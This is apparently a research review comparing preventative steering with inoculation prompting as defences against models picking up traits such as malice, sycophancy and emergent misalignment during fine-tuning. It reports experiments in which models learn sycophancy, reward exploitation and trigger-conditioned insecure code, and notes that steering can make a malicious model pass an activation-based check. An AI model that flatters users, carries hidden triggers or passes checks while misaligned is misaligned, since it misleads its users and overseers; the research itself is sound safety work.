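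Steering and prompting differed most clearly in tests with languages. The researchers trained Mistral-Small-24B on maths answers, half in Spanish and half in French. They built a Spanish vector from 50 examples kept out of training. Adding it during training left less Spanish in the finished model's answers than the best of six prompting set-ups did. When the training data also included German, adding both the Spanish and French vectors produced a model that answered almost entirely in German. Prompts that named two languages shifted the model in the same direction, but much less.

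Steering could also increase a trait. Subtracting the Spanish vector during training made the finished model use far more Spanish, as the one-number example of preventative steering predicts. Prompting did not do this, since an instruction never to speak Spanish made the model use less Spanish afterwards, possibly because the model responds more to the mention of Spanish than to the word "never". The researchers could also use steering to adjust the proportions of different languages. Adding the Spanish vector alone left the model using more French than German, but also subtracting a tenth of the German vector made the two about equal.

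The sycophancy setting uses Wichers and colleagues' task. In the training data, a user proposes a solution to a greatest-common-divisor problem and is always right, so the model learns to agree. The model is then tested on whether it also agrees with wrong solutions. Steering almost eliminated this agreement in Gemma 2B without lowering its accuracy on problems where the user proposed nothing. This worked only with a vector built from prompts close to the maths task, and a vector built from general prompts about sycophancy did worse than inoculation prompting. Subtracting the vector during training made the model more sycophantic, but training with an instruction not to be sycophantic did not.

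A model can achieve a low score on this test without correcting the user, because the score counts only answers that agree with a false claim. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* rebuilt the task so that models could not use shortcuts, and found that prompting rarely led them to reject the false claim and give the right answer. This might also be true of steered models.

The other two settings tested emergent misalignment, using 6,000 deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions with Qwen3-32B and about 1,000 examples of cheating on tasks with Mistral-Small-24B. Both methods cut misalignment to zero. A critic objected that there was very little to cut, since only 2.6% of answers were misaligned after undefended training in the first setting and 1.4% in the second. The test asked the familiar set of eight questions many times each. Repetition doesn't broaden the test, and a 1.4%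 rate could come from a single question that draws a misaligned answer 11% of the time.

The objection is a good one, so these two settings can't show whether steering and prompting work equally well against emergent misalignment, nor can they establish small differences between the two when researchers subtract the vector. Subtracting the malice vector did raise misalignment in the cheating setting but had no effect in the trivia setting. The language and sycophancy results don't depend on these eight questions, so they still support combining and subtracting vectors, though mainly for an easily measured trait such as language.

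### Is inoculation steering by another route?

An inoculation prompt changes the activations of every token after it, so it may just be a way of adding a vector. To test this, Grant and colleagues ran 2,340 malicious conversations through the original Qwen2.5-7B with and without an inoculation prompt. At each layer, they averaged the difference in activations over the tokens after the prompt. The result resembles the ordinary malice vector, with a cosine similarity of 0.61 at layer 20, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

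They then trained with these vectors added at all 28 layers, with a coefficient of 1 and no prompt. The vectors protected about as well as the prompts or better. Vectors from a single prompt left a malice score of 2.6, compared with 1.7 for the prompt itself. Vectors from the set of three prompts left a score of 13.0, compared with 31.6 for the prompts themselves.

The prompts and the vectors meant to imitate them led to similar outcomes through different training signals. Before training, the researchers compared the activation gradients under each and found an average cosine similarity of 0.428. The gradient with no defence was closer to the prompted one, at 0.665, and this held at every layer.

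This is good evidence against the simplest version of the idea, that a prompt adds the same vector to every token. A prompt can change a threat and the word "the" by different amounts, but adding an average vector changes both equally. The test is weaker evidence against steering in general, because the imitation was probably too strong. Additions accumulate in the residual stream, so adding the full difference again at each layer counts much of it repeatedly. If the prompt caused the same difference at all 28 layers, the added vectors would total 28 times that difference by the end. A better imitation would add at each layer only what earlier additions had not already supplied. It might match the prompt's gradient more closely, and it would be easy to try.

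For now it seems safest to treat preventative steering and asking for the trait in the training prompt as different methods with the same aim. They fail in different cases. On Qwen3-4B, for example, prompting lowers the hallucination score to 56.3, while steering barely lowers it.

### Choosing between a prompt and a vector

Prompting is much easier to use than steering. The developer edits only the training text, so the method works through a commercial fine-tuning service, which is how Tan and colleagues ran it on GPT-4.1. Steering requires access to the model's activations and a vector for the trait, which the standard recipe failed to produce for Qwen3-4B. Prompting held malice to 2.2 on that model. Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, note that developers already use inoculation prompting on frontier models and that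 it adds no training data. Prompting may also suit reinforcement learning better. Steering badly damaged maths learning there, whereas Tan and colleagues cite work by Azarbal and colleagues in which inoculation prompts reduced the exploiting of flawed rewards.

A training prompt can also express a condition, which a single vector added equally to every token seems unable to do. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on code that was insecure only when a secret marker appeared in the request. Adding a prompt that described the assistant as evil only when an unusual token appears prevented most of the resulting misalignment, even though the prompt never named the marker. A prompt that simply described the assistant as evil prevented much less of it.

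With prompting, developers can still use interpretability as an independent check on the finished model. For example, they can test for malice by measuring how far the model's activations lie along the malice vector. In Grant and colleagues' experiments, undefended training moved the activations 5.7 units towards malice and prompting moved them 2.2 units towards it, but steering moved them 7.0 units away. By that measure the steered model looks safer than the original model, although it is clearly more malicious. Steering interferes with the quantity that the check measures, even though it doesn't train the model to fool the check, so a developer who steers needs some other test.

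Vectors are easier to adjust than prompts because the coefficient can take any value, while the number of prompts can change only in whole steps. On the malicious data in capitals, going from two prompts to three raised malice from 2.1 to 32.7 and the share of capitals from 2.4% to 50.1%. Vectors can also be added together and used to reduce a trait that the model already has. The side effects of prompts are harder to predict. In two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested, prompting made the finished model more likely to misbehave when a user asked it to.

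A developer fine-tuning a clean model on suspect data should probably start with one fixed prompt asking for the trait, placed in the user's message, and compute the loss only on the answers. This takes little effort to try, and in comparisons where the two methods had similar drawbacks, it protected better than steering on most models and traits. The developer should then check that the model has learned the task, since a single prompt can block that learning too. Steering is the better choice if the model already has the trait, if the prompt blocks too much, or if the developer wants to control the balance between several traits.

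## First explanation: the vector removes the pressure to learn the trait

According to Anthropic, training on malicious data pushes a model to become malicious because a malicious model predicts malicious answers better. The vector already makes the model malicious during training, so changing the weights to make it malicious improves its predictions less. Anthropic describes this as "relieving it of the pressure" to adjust its own personality.

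The persona vectors team's *follow up experiments on preventative steering* makes the argument more persuasive by separating learning a task from taking on the character behind the answers. If the vector already supplies the character, the model only has to learn the task. This fits Kaczér and colleagues' finding that their smaller model, when steered, still learned to write insecure code but no longer became broadly misaligned.

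The argument has four premises:

1. The training data push the model's activations towards the trait.
2. Adding the vector supplies that shift, so the model fits the data better with the vector than without it.
3. Once the vector supplies the shift, no pressure remains on the weights to produce it.
4. The weights have therefore not moved towards the trait, and removing the vector leaves the model with its old character.

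### Explaining away

Researchers also call this idea explaining away, a term from probability theory. If the grass is wet, it has probably rained. If you then learn that the sprinkler was on, rain becomes less likely, because the sprinkler already accounts for the wet grass. In the same way, the vector already accounts for the malice in the training answers, so the weights don't have to change to produce it.

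Bhalla and colleagues give the idea a mathematical form for preference training. In their account, the ideal result of training is

$$\log \pi^*(y \mid x) = \log \pi_0(y \mid x) + \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i \log c_i(x, y) + K(x)$$

Here $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is the original model's probability of answer $y$ given prompt $x$, and $\pi^*$ is the probability after training. Each $c_i$ scores how strongly the answer shows some concept, such as accuracy or flattery, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for drifting from the original model. $K(x)$ depends only on the prompt. Every concept that the preferred answers share adds a term to the sum, including concepts the developer never meant to reward. The formula assumes that the concepts are statistically independent.

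A vector or prompt that makes flattering answers more likely adds flattery to the starting point, $\log \pi_0$. If the target stays the same, training has that much less flattery to add. This assumption is reasonable in ordinary fine-tuning, where the training text fixes the target. Bhalla and colleagues treat four methods as versions of this operation: steering, inoculation prompting, filtering the data, and subtracting a concept's score from the reward. All four reduced the traits they had planted in Llama's training data, though filtering individual tokens worked less well for diffuse traits such as formality. This result supports the methods more than the explanation, because other explanations of steering also predict that the traits will shrink.

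The two inoculation teams make the same argument for prompts. Wichers and colleagues sketch a model in which training brings a trait to whatever level the training signal rewards most, regardless of the prompt. A prompt that already brings out the trait at that level leaves nothing to learn. Prompts that elicit the trait more strongly should therefore protect better, and in the experiments they mostly did. Tan and colleagues similarly argue that a good prompt narrows the gap between how strongly the model shows the trait and how strongly the data show it. With a vector in place of the prompt, this is the one-number example of preventative steering, in which protection is complete when the developer adds exactly as much of the trait as the data contain.

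### Do the data push towards the trait?

To measure the push, Grant and colleagues compare two directions at layer 20. One is the trait vector $v$. The other is the descent direction, which is minus the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation. For the activation $h_t$ at token $t$, they compute

$$C_t = \cos\left(-\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_t},\; v\right)$$

and average it over tokens. A positive value means that the training signal is amplifying: it would move the activation towards the trait. A negative value means that the signal is attenuating.

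The values are small. On the malicious data, the average cosine for the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was 0.0122 on a scale from −1 to 1. Two random directions in the model's 3,584-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine of about 0.017, positive or negative, so 0.0122 would mean nothing for a single token. It is informative as an average over 200 training conversations because chance values mostly cancel. The average along a random direction was close to zero.

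The table gives the starting value for each of the seven traits, next to the rise in the trait score after undefended training.

| Trait | Starting cosine | Rise in trait score |
|---|---|---|
| Pirate speech | 0.0233 | 87.9 |
| Malice | 0.0122 | 91.6 |
| Hallucination | 0.0090 | 78.9 |
| Optimism | 0.0062 | 11.0 |
| Capitals | 0.0055 | 97.8 |
| Spanish | 0.0011 | 78.0 |
| Sycophancy | −0.0013 | 92.6 |

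Six of the seven signals are amplifying, as the explanation requires. The malice signal is also amplifying on Qwen3-4B (0.0186), Qwen2.5-14B (0.0112) and Llama (0.0034). During undefended training on the malicious data, its cosine fell from 0.0122 to −0.0041, as we would expect if learning the trait relieved the pressure.

Sycophancy is one exception. Its signal starts out slightly attenuating, yet the model learns the trait about as thoroughly as it learns malice. Hallucination on Qwen3-4B is another. Grant and colleagues averaged the gradient over tokens before taking the cosine, so their value is not comparable with those in the table, but it was clearly negative (−0.1406) and stayed negative at all five layers they tried. Undefended training still raised the hallucination score to 99.2.

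These exceptions might not be fatal, because training changes activations only through the weights, which all the tokens share. To a first approximation, one step of plain gradient descent changes the activation at token $t$ by

$$\Delta h_t \approx -\eta \sum_{t'} J_t J_{t'}^{\top} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_{t'}}$$

where $J_t$ records how much each weight affects the activation at token $t$. The change at one token therefore depends on the gradients at every token in the conversation. Grant and colleagues took single steps on 100 malicious conversations and compared the real change with the descent direction. The two pointed in related directions but were far from identical, and the real change pointed towards malice only in the later layers. So a slightly negative average could accompany a growing trait. It is also possible that the model learns sycophancy mainly along directions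 other than the sycophancy vector, which would be a bigger problem for the explanation, because the vector would then be supplying something the data did not ask for.

### Does the vector make the data easier to fit?

When the signal is amplifying, a small enough dose of the vector must lower the loss. Because steering adds $\epsilon v$ at every token, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\epsilon} = \sum_t \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_t} \cdot v$$

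This is minus the total training signal along the vector. While the signal is amplifying, the loss falls as the coefficient rises, reaching its minimum where the signal changes sign. On the malicious data, the minimum was at a coefficient of 0.75. For sycophancy, the signal starts out slightly attenuating, so the same reasoning suggests that almost any positive coefficient makes the data harder to fit. This could be wrong for very small coefficients, because the average cosine is only a proxy for the sum in the formula. Steering at a coefficient of 2 still prevented 62% of the rise in sycophancy.

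This explanation is right only if the loss is lower at the coefficients that protect the model. Grant and colleagues checked this by running the malicious data through Qwen2.5-7B before any fine-tuning. The table gives the average loss per token, excluding prompt tokens, and the corresponding typical probability.

| Added to the model | Loss per token | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.703 | 2.5% |
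| Malice vector, coefficient 2 | 3.968 | 1.9% |
| Random vector of the same length | 3.938 | 1.9% |
| Malicious inoculation prompts | 3.358 | 3.5% |
| Neutral prompts | 3.831 | 2.2% |

The inoculation prompts lower the average loss, as expected under this explanation. The malice vector at its standard coefficient raises it about as much as a random vector does, yet the malice vector prevents most of the trait and the random vector gives almost no protection. Two vectors can evidently have similar effects on the average loss and very different effects on what the model learns.

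The vector lowers the loss only at coefficients up to 1, but protection keeps improving at much larger ones. The malice score after training was 63.3 at a coefficient of 1, 33.3 at 2 and 2.8 at 9. If the vector protected the model by improving the fit, protection would stop improving at a coefficient near 0.75.

The measurements on other models show the same pattern. Each row gives the change in the starting loss and the malice score after training.

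| Model | Defence | Change in loss | Malice after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Vector, coefficient 2 | −0.112 | 42.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Vector, coefficient 9 | +3.297 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | One prompt | −0.083 | 2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Vector, coefficient 3 | +0.385 | 62.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Vector, coefficient 9 | +4.433 | 22.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Ten prompts in rotation | −0.629 | 64.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | One prompt | −0.678 | 0.9 |
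| Llama-3.1-8B | Vector, coefficient 6 | +3.727 | 55.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Vector, coefficient 9 | +7.269 | 23.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | One prompt | −0.139 | 0.9 |

On every model, the coefficient that protects best makes the data far harder to predict. On Llama the loss rose by 7.269, which means that the typical token became more than a thousand times less probable. Similarly, on Qwen2.5-7B, the Spanish vector at a coefficient of 2 raised the loss on Spanish answers by 4.5 and blocked the trait completely.

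The table also fits poorly with the prompt version of the explanation. Every prompt lowers the loss, but the size of the reduction doesn't reliably predict the protection. On Qwen2.5-14B, a single prompt lowered the loss barely more than ten rotating prompts did, yet the malice score was 0.9 with the single prompt and 64.1 with the rotating ones. On Qwen3-4B, the vector lowered the loss slightly more than the single prompt did but protected much less. The loss before training probably explains only part of the protection for prompts too, which fits the earlier finding that a rotating set is weak because of how its updates add up over many steps.

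Still, the loss curves give some support to the idea that the data contain a certain amount of a trait and that a developer can supply it. With the malicious prompts in place, the loss was lowest at a coefficient of 0.25 instead of 0.75, apparently because the prompts had supplied most of the malice that the data required and left less for the vector to add. On the same malicious data, the sycophancy vector lowered the loss only when the researchers subtracted it, presumably because malicious answers are less flattering than the model's usual ones. The sycophancy vector also gave little protection against malice, as we would expect of a vector that supplies nothing useful.

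### Is there any pressure left?

The claim that no pressure remains holds at most along the trait vector, since the weights still have to learn everything in the data other than the trait. It holds there at the start of training if the coefficient minimizes the loss, because the signal along the vector then sums to zero. A coefficient of 1 is close to that minimum, and the model trained with it still learned about two thirds of the malice it would have learned without any vector.

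A more direct test is to remove the pressure without adding the vector. Grant and colleagues did this by deleting the gradient's component along the malice vector, and the model ended up about as malicious as it does after ordinary training. Relieving the pressure along the vector therefore does not protect a model by itself.

A defender of this explanation could reply that deleting part of the gradient does not closely reproduce the effects of steering. Adding the vector changes what the later layers predict, and so changes the model's errors in every direction, including those unrelated to $v$. This seems right, so the deletion experiment is evidence only against a narrow reading, in which the pressure is the gradient along the trait vector. On a broader reading, the pressure is all the prediction error that malice would remove. If so, adding the vector should reduce the error, but at the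 standard coefficient the average error grows.

The pressure also persists during training. At several points in the steered run, Grant and colleagues removed the vector and measured the signal. The cosine rose from 0.0122 at the start to 0.0308 at the end, so without the vector the same data would have pushed the finished model towards malice more consistently than they had pushed the original. In the same kind of test, the signal along the capitals vector grew from 0.0055 to 0.0998. The signal also grew on Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-14B. This is compatible with the explanation, which only says that the vector relieves the pressure while it is present.

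The last premise, that the model keeps its original character, fails in several cases. Steering pushed optimism below its original level, and did the same to sycophancy when the training data were clean. The clearest case is a model that has already learned the trait. After Grant and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the milder malicious data, the same data no longer pushed it towards malice, so a vector had no pressure to relieve. The starting cosine, averaged over all tokens, was −0.0039, compared with 0.0141 for the original model. Yet a second round of training with the vector added removed nearly all of the model's malice, while a second round without it lowered the score only from 34.3 to 30.3.

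### What can the defenders reply?

One reply is that, in some settings, a low coefficient both lowers the loss and gives some protection, which is consistent with the explanation. On Qwen2.5-7B, a coefficient of 1 lowers the loss and prevents about a third of the malice. On Qwen3-4B, a coefficient of 2 lowers the loss and prevents more than half.

Another reply is that an average over tokens can hide a large improvement on the few that matter. Suppose a tenth of the tokens in the malicious answers carry the malice, and the vector lowers the loss on those by 1 but raises it by 0.4 on the rest. The average loss then rises by 0.26, almost exactly the rise that Grant and colleagues measured at a coefficient of 2. The assumed numbers are invented, but they show that the measured rise is compatible with a large drop in loss on the malicious tokens. Grant and colleagues did not measure the loss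 on those tokens separately, and they leave the question open.

This is the best reply available, but it doesn't fit some of the results well. The malice vector and the random vector raised the loss by nearly the same amount. If the malice vector lowered the loss on malicious tokens, it must have raised the loss on the other tokens more than the random vector did. That could happen, since a meaningful vector may interfere with ordinary words in ways that a random one doesn't. The reply is much harder to believe at a coefficient of 9, where the loss on the three other models rose by between 3.3 and 7.3 per token and the protection was even better.

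The test would take little compute because it needs no training. A researcher could run each malicious answer through the original model twice, once with an instruction to be evil and once with a neutral one, and mark the tokens that the evil instruction makes much more probable. They could then measure the loss on those tokens at each steering coefficient. If the loss keeps falling at coefficients of 2 and above, the explanation is much more plausible than the averages suggest. If it rises along with the loss on the other tokens, relieving the pressure to learn the trait can't be the reason that strong steering works.

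Defenders of this explanation could also object to the choice of data. Every answer in the malicious set is malicious, so the vector cannot steer the model towards a harmless way of fitting it. The explanation was always more plausible for insecure code or new facts, which a model can learn without acquiring the trait. In Kaczér and colleagues' results on narrow bad advice, a low coefficient let the model learn the advice without the trait on medical data, as the explanation predicts, but not on legal data. Grant and colleagues' loss measurements cover openly expressed traits, so the explanation has not yet been tested in the same way on the kind of data that suits it best.

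### How much protection could relief account for?

For malice on Qwen2.5-7B, the loss measurements suggest that relieving the pressure to learn the trait accounts for at most roughly half of the protection at the standard coefficient of 2, and less than a third at 9. Coefficients up to 1 lower the loss, and a coefficient of 1 reduces the malice score by 28 points, compared with 58 points at a coefficient of 2. The true share may be smaller, because the signal along the vector changes sign before the coefficient reaches 1. It may also be larger, if the loss on the malicious tokens behaves differently from the average.

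This explanation fits inoculation prompting better, because the prompts do lower the loss and do little for a model that already has the trait. For steering, the loss is a bad guide to choosing the coefficient. A developer who chose the coefficient that gave the lowest loss on the malicious data would pick 0.75, and would get a model with more than two thirds of the malice it would have learned without the vector.

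## Second explanation: training pushes back against the vector

On the malicious data, the trait vector makes the answers easier to predict only at low coefficients, with the best fit at about 0.75, but protection keeps improving up to a coefficient of 9. A second explanation is that past 0.75, the model with the vector added is more malicious than the answers it has to predict. Training can then lower the loss by making the model's own activations less malicious, so the weights learn to cancel part of the vector. That change remains after the developer removes the vector, and it keeps the model away from the trait.

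The one-number example of preventative steering behaves this way at $s = 2$, where training lowers the model's own trait level to −1. If the data contained none of the trait and fitted best at a total of 0, adding 1 during training would also leave the model at −1. Pressure relief can't explain this second drop, because data without the trait don't push the model toward it.

### Why the push reverses where the loss is lowest

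By the chain rule, the slope of the loss as the coefficient grows is minus the total training signal along the vector. Write $P$ for that signal, the total push that gradient descent exerts on the model's own activations in the direction of the vector:

$$P(\epsilon) = -\sum_t \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_t} \cdot v = -\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\epsilon}$$

Close to the coefficient $\epsilon^*$ where the loss is lowest and $P$ is zero, the loss curve is roughly a parabola with some curvature $\kappa$, so

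$$\mathcal{L}(\epsilon) \approx \mathcal{L}(\epsilon^*) + \tfrac{1}{2}\kappa(\epsilon - \epsilon^*)^2 \quad\text{and}\quad P(\epsilon) \approx -\kappa(\epsilon - \epsilon^*)$$

When steering goes past the strength that minimizes the loss, training pushes the model back towards that minimum, in proportion to the overshoot. The rising loss and the push away from the trait both come from the slope of the loss curve. The two explanations are therefore less opposed than they look, since pressure relief describes steering weaker than the minimum and push-back describes steering stronger than it.

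Grant and colleagues checked the relationship on the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They used the malice and sycophancy vectors, malicious and ordinary answers, and several prompts, which gave 44 loss curves. In every curve, the total push changed sign within 0.06 of the coefficient with the lowest loss. This has to be true mathematically, so it mainly confirms that their measurements work. The more useful result is that the average cosine between the training signal and the vector, the measure they use elsewhere, changed sign within 0.41 of the minimum, and typically within 0.18. The cosine is therefore a decent guide to where the push reverses but a poor one to its strength, because it ignores the length of the gradient.

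### Measuring the reversal

On 200 malicious conversations, the average cosine along the malice vector was 0.0122 for the original model, meaning the data pushed the activations towards malice. With the malice vector added at a coefficient of 2, the average was −0.0214, so the same data pushed the activations away from malice.

Part of this pushback would happen with any vector. Training also pushed back against a random vector of the same length, and the shift along that vector's direction was larger than the shift the malice vector caused along its own. But the data exert almost no push along a random direction, so there was almost nothing to reverse. With the random vector added, the training signal along the malice direction still amplified the trait. Inoculation prompts moved that signal to about zero (0.0023), while neutral prompts left it at 0.0145.

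The push-back reaches the weights, at least in the first training step. Grant and colleagues repeated their single training steps on 100 malicious conversations with the vector present, then removed it and measured how the activations had moved. The step taken with the vector moved them less towards malice than the step without it in 88% of the conversations at layer 16, and in all of them at layers 20 and 24.

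If the push works like a spring, it should weaken as the weights adjust, and it does. With the vector present, the cosine went from −0.0226 at the start of training to −0.0040 at the end. (The starting value differs from −0.0214 because it comes from 100 conversations.) The push also weakened on Qwen3-4B, where the cosine went from −0.0240 to −0.0087, and on Qwen2.5-14B, where it went from −0.0258 to −0.0049.

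When the model was trained with the vector and measured without it, its average position along the malice direction moved from −22.8 to −30.2, then stayed within 0.6 units over the second half of training. Training without the vector moved it the other way, to −16.8. Only differences between these positions are meaningful, because the zero point is arbitrary. The shifts measured over the whole training set were similar, at 7.0 units away from malice with steering and 5.7 units towards it without.

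These measurements fit push-back well, but the steered model still learned some malice, presumably along other directions or in the later layers.

### Editing the gradient

To find out whether the reversal causes the protection, Grant and colleagues changed the gradient directly. They left the model's predictions alone and edited the gradient on its way back through the network, at every token and at the output of all 28 layers. Let $g$ be the descent direction for one activation, $\hat{v}$ the malice vector scaled to length 1, and $p = g \cdot \hat{v}$ the part of $g$ that lies along it. They tried three edits:

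- **Forced attenuation** replaces $g$ with $g - p\hat{v} - |p|\hat{v}$, so the part along the vector always points away from malice.
- **Forced amplification** replaces $g$ with $g - p\hat{v} + |p|\hat{v}$, so that part always points towards malice.
- **Deletion** replaces $g$ with $g - p\hat{v}$, which leaves no push along the vector in either direction.

The table gives malice scores after one pass through the data.

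| Training data and defence | No edit | Forced attenuation | Forced amplification | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, undefended | 90.0 | 0.5 | 96.1 | 89.6 |
| Malicious, vector at 2 | 23.6 | 0.4 | 91.5 | 43.2 |
| Malicious, three prompts in rotation | 1.2 | 0.1 | 90.7 | 1.1 |
| Ordinary, undefended | 0.0 | 0.0 | 97.7 | 0.0 |

Reversing the training signal along the malice vector almost eliminated malice, even though the vector was never added to the model. Forcing the signal towards malice made a model trained on harmless answers malicious. The same edits along a random direction left the undefended model's malice score between 90.2 and 91.8. So the sign of the training signal along the malice vector can determine whether the model acquires the trait.

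The edits also made the models less coherent, though by different amounts. Forced attenuation lowered coherence on malicious data from 89.4 to 81.8, a modest drop given that it removed the trait. Forced amplification lowered it to 31.0, and the model that became malicious on harmless data scored only 47.5 for coherence. That model scored very high for malice, but many of its answers were badly broken, so it is a less natural example of a malicious character than you would expect from its malice score.

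Deletion under steering is the most informative edit because it tests whether push-back along the vector protects a steered model. It raised malice from 23.6 to 43.2, whereas editing along random directions under steering gave scores from 20.8 to 31.0. The rise is therefore too large to be the usual effect of editing the gradient, and some of the protection depends on push-back along the vector. But most of the protection survived: with deletion, the steered model scored 46 points lower than the unsteered one (43.2 against 89.6), compared with 66 points lower without deletion. By this estimate, push-back exactly along the malice vector accounts for about 30% of the protection over one pass.

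The remaining 70% could still be push-back in other directions. Adding the vector changes the whole gradient, and Grant and colleagues found that 65% of that change (by squared size) lay along a single direction, whose cosine with the malice vector was 0.254. At most about 8% of the total change lay along the malice vector itself. Deletion removes only that part, and some of the rest may also push the model away from malice. Deleting the main direction of the change instead of the malice vector would test this.

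Deletion also doesn't fully prevent movement along the vector. It removes the gradient's push along the vector at each activation, but the remaining weight updates can still move activations that way, because the same weights serve many directions and many tokens. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found a similar weakness in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. He extracted a small set of directions that separate reckless from cautious speakers, then removed them from the weight gradient throughout fine-tuning on narrow bad data. Broad misalignment was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the edit. Removing the same directions from the activations during training cut it from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%. However, removing the directions from the activations also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour. The two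 interventions trained different sets of weights, so they are only loosely comparable. Still, both studies suggest that removing the push along a trait's direction does little unless the model's forward computation also changes. The rerouting that Ustaomeroglu and Qu saw in long training runs is one possible reason, since a model can reach the same behaviour through unblocked features.

One result in the editing experiments doesn't fit the push-back account neatly. When the vector is present and the training answers are ordinary, the model shows far more malice than the answers do, so the push-back should be strong and flipping the sign of the push-back should make the model malicious. But malice peaked at only 1.0, compared with 98.4 for the same edit without the vector. Grant and colleagues counted only checkpoints with a coherence of at least 20, so the model may have become incoherent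 before it turned malicious.

The editing results come from a single pass through the data because longer runs destroy the model. After three passes with forced attenuation, the loss had fallen to 2.03 and then climbed to 7.61, coherence was 0, and the activations had moved from −22.8 to −859.8 along the malice direction. In ordinary training, the pushes at different tokens partly cancel, and the total fades as the weights adjust. Forced attenuation gives every token a push of the same sign at every step, so nothing stops the drift. The experiment shows the direction of the push's effect but gives little indication of how much malice a steered model would acquire over a full run.

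### Removing a trait the model already has

If a model has already acquired the trait, the data put little pressure on it that a vector could relieve, so only the push-back explanation predicts that steering during fine-tuning will make the model less malicious.

Grant and colleagues retrained the Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model that had reached a malice score of 91.7 after training on openly malicious data, using the same data again. Without the vector, it ended at 91.4. Adding the vector with coefficients of 0.5, 2 and 9 lowered that final score by 8.9, 61.0 and 88.4 points respectively. At every coefficient, the reduction was within 2.8 points of the amount of malice the same coefficient had prevented in the original model. So whether the model is already malicious when training starts makes little difference at any coefficient tested, not just at 2.

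They repeated the test on models with milder malice. The table includes the average cosine between the training signal and the malice vector at the start of the second round.

| First round of training | Malice before second round | After, no vector | After, vector at 2 | Cosine, no vector | Cosine, vector at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 35.0 | 32.7 | 2.1 | −0.0042 | −0.0414 |
| 146 steps | 41.3 | 32.5 | 1.7 | −0.0034 | −0.0412 |
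| 439 steps | 34.3 | 30.3 | 2.1 | −0.0039 | −0.0414 |

In all three models, the data had already stopped pushing towards malice. Adding the vector made the push away from malice about ten times stronger by this measure, and nearly all the malice disappeared.

The effect extends to all the other traits except hallucination. A model that scored 97.8 out of 100 for writing in capitals dropped to 25.1 after a second round of training with the capitals vector. A model trained to be optimistic dropped to 72.1, below the original model's 77.7. The effect is weaker when the loss covers only the assistant's answers. In that version, a model that scored 91.6 for malice ended at 44.2 with the vector and 92.5 without it.

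A developer who inherits a flattering or malicious model, along with more of the data that made it that way, could in principle improve it by training on that data with the vector added. Training on good data seems simpler, and the experiments don't compare the two approaches. But they do show that training on the bad data doesn't have to make the model worse if the vector's coefficient is high enough.

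### Steering on harmless data

Training runs on clean data by the persona vectors team also distinguish between the two explanations. When the team added the vectors at every layer, sycophancy and hallucination fell to about zero, whether the model was trained on correct medical answers or on answers it had written itself.

The self-written answers are a cleaner test than the correct medical answers, which might themselves have made the model more careful. On average, no model can predict a text better than the model that sampled it from its own probabilities. The model's expected gradient on its own text is therefore zero in every direction, and training on that text should leave it roughly unchanged. Because the text creates no pressure towards sycophancy or hallucination, pressure relief predicts no change. Push-back predicts the fall that the team saw, because the loss is lowest at a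 coefficient of zero and any positive coefficient supplies too much of the trait.

In the preliminary run on those medical answers, the share of mistaken answers dropped from 12% to 4% with the malice vector at a coefficient of 3. It dropped by the same amount without the vector, so the push-back did not stop the model from learning medicine.

This mechanism can reduce flattery below its level before fine-tuning, which a developer might welcome, but it can weaken good traits in the same way. If the vector for an unwanted trait also contains some warmth or confidence, training will push the model away from those too, even when the data are harmless and the trait was never a risk. A model could also score near zero on hallucination because it has become reluctant to answer. MMLU wouldn't reveal this, because its multiple-choice questions always require an answer.

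### Steering the other way

If the weights compensate for steering during training, subtracting the vector should strengthen the trait, as it did in the Spanish and sycophancy experiments. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, tested this on emergent misalignment by training a 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model on bad medical advice while steering its activations away from a direction for misaligned behaviour. They used full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, whereas Grant and colleagues used LoRA.

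Without steering, an average of 24.2% of the model's answers to the eight standard questions were coherent and misaligned across three training seeds. Subtracting the direction raised the average to 49.7%, with an increase of 23 to 27 percentage points in each seed. With random vectors of the same length, the rate was between 15.5% and 19.4%, somewhat below the unsteered level. Drake and Eberstadt conclude that the optimiser compensates for the subtraction by building more of the persona than it otherwise would.

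The result confirms that compensation happens in full fine-tuning and for emergent misalignment, not only for openly malicious data. It doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, because pressure relief predicts the same result. Subtracting the trait vector makes the bad advice harder to fit, which increases the pressure that adding the vector would relieve.

They also steered towards the persona while training on insecure code, and the finished model was no more broadly misaligned than one trained with a random vector. They take this as a sign that broad misalignment isn't simply movement along one direction. That may be right, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. Adding a trait's direction during training and removing it afterwards is preventative steering, and under both explanations it should leave the model with less of the trait. The code data also cause little broad misalignment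 in a model of this size.

### Predicting which vector will protect

Developers can use push-back to check a vector before training. They run a few hundred training conversations through the original model with the vector added, compute the gradient once, and see whether the push along the trait direction has turned negative.

Grant and colleagues used this to predict how the malice and sycophancy vectors would perform on each other's data. With the malice vector at a coefficient of 5, the cosine dropped to −0.037 or lower both along the malice direction on malicious data and along the sycophancy direction on sycophantic data. With the sycophancy vector at the same coefficient, it dropped to −0.044 along the sycophancy direction but stayed positive, at 0.007, along the malice direction at layer 20. They therefore predicted that the malice vector would protect against both traits and the sycophancy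 vector only against sycophancy.

The training runs confirmed this, as the sycophancy vector gave little protection against malice. Comparing the vectors themselves could not have predicted the difference, because similarity between two vectors is symmetric. The asymmetry comes from how adding each vector changes the model's errors on each dataset.

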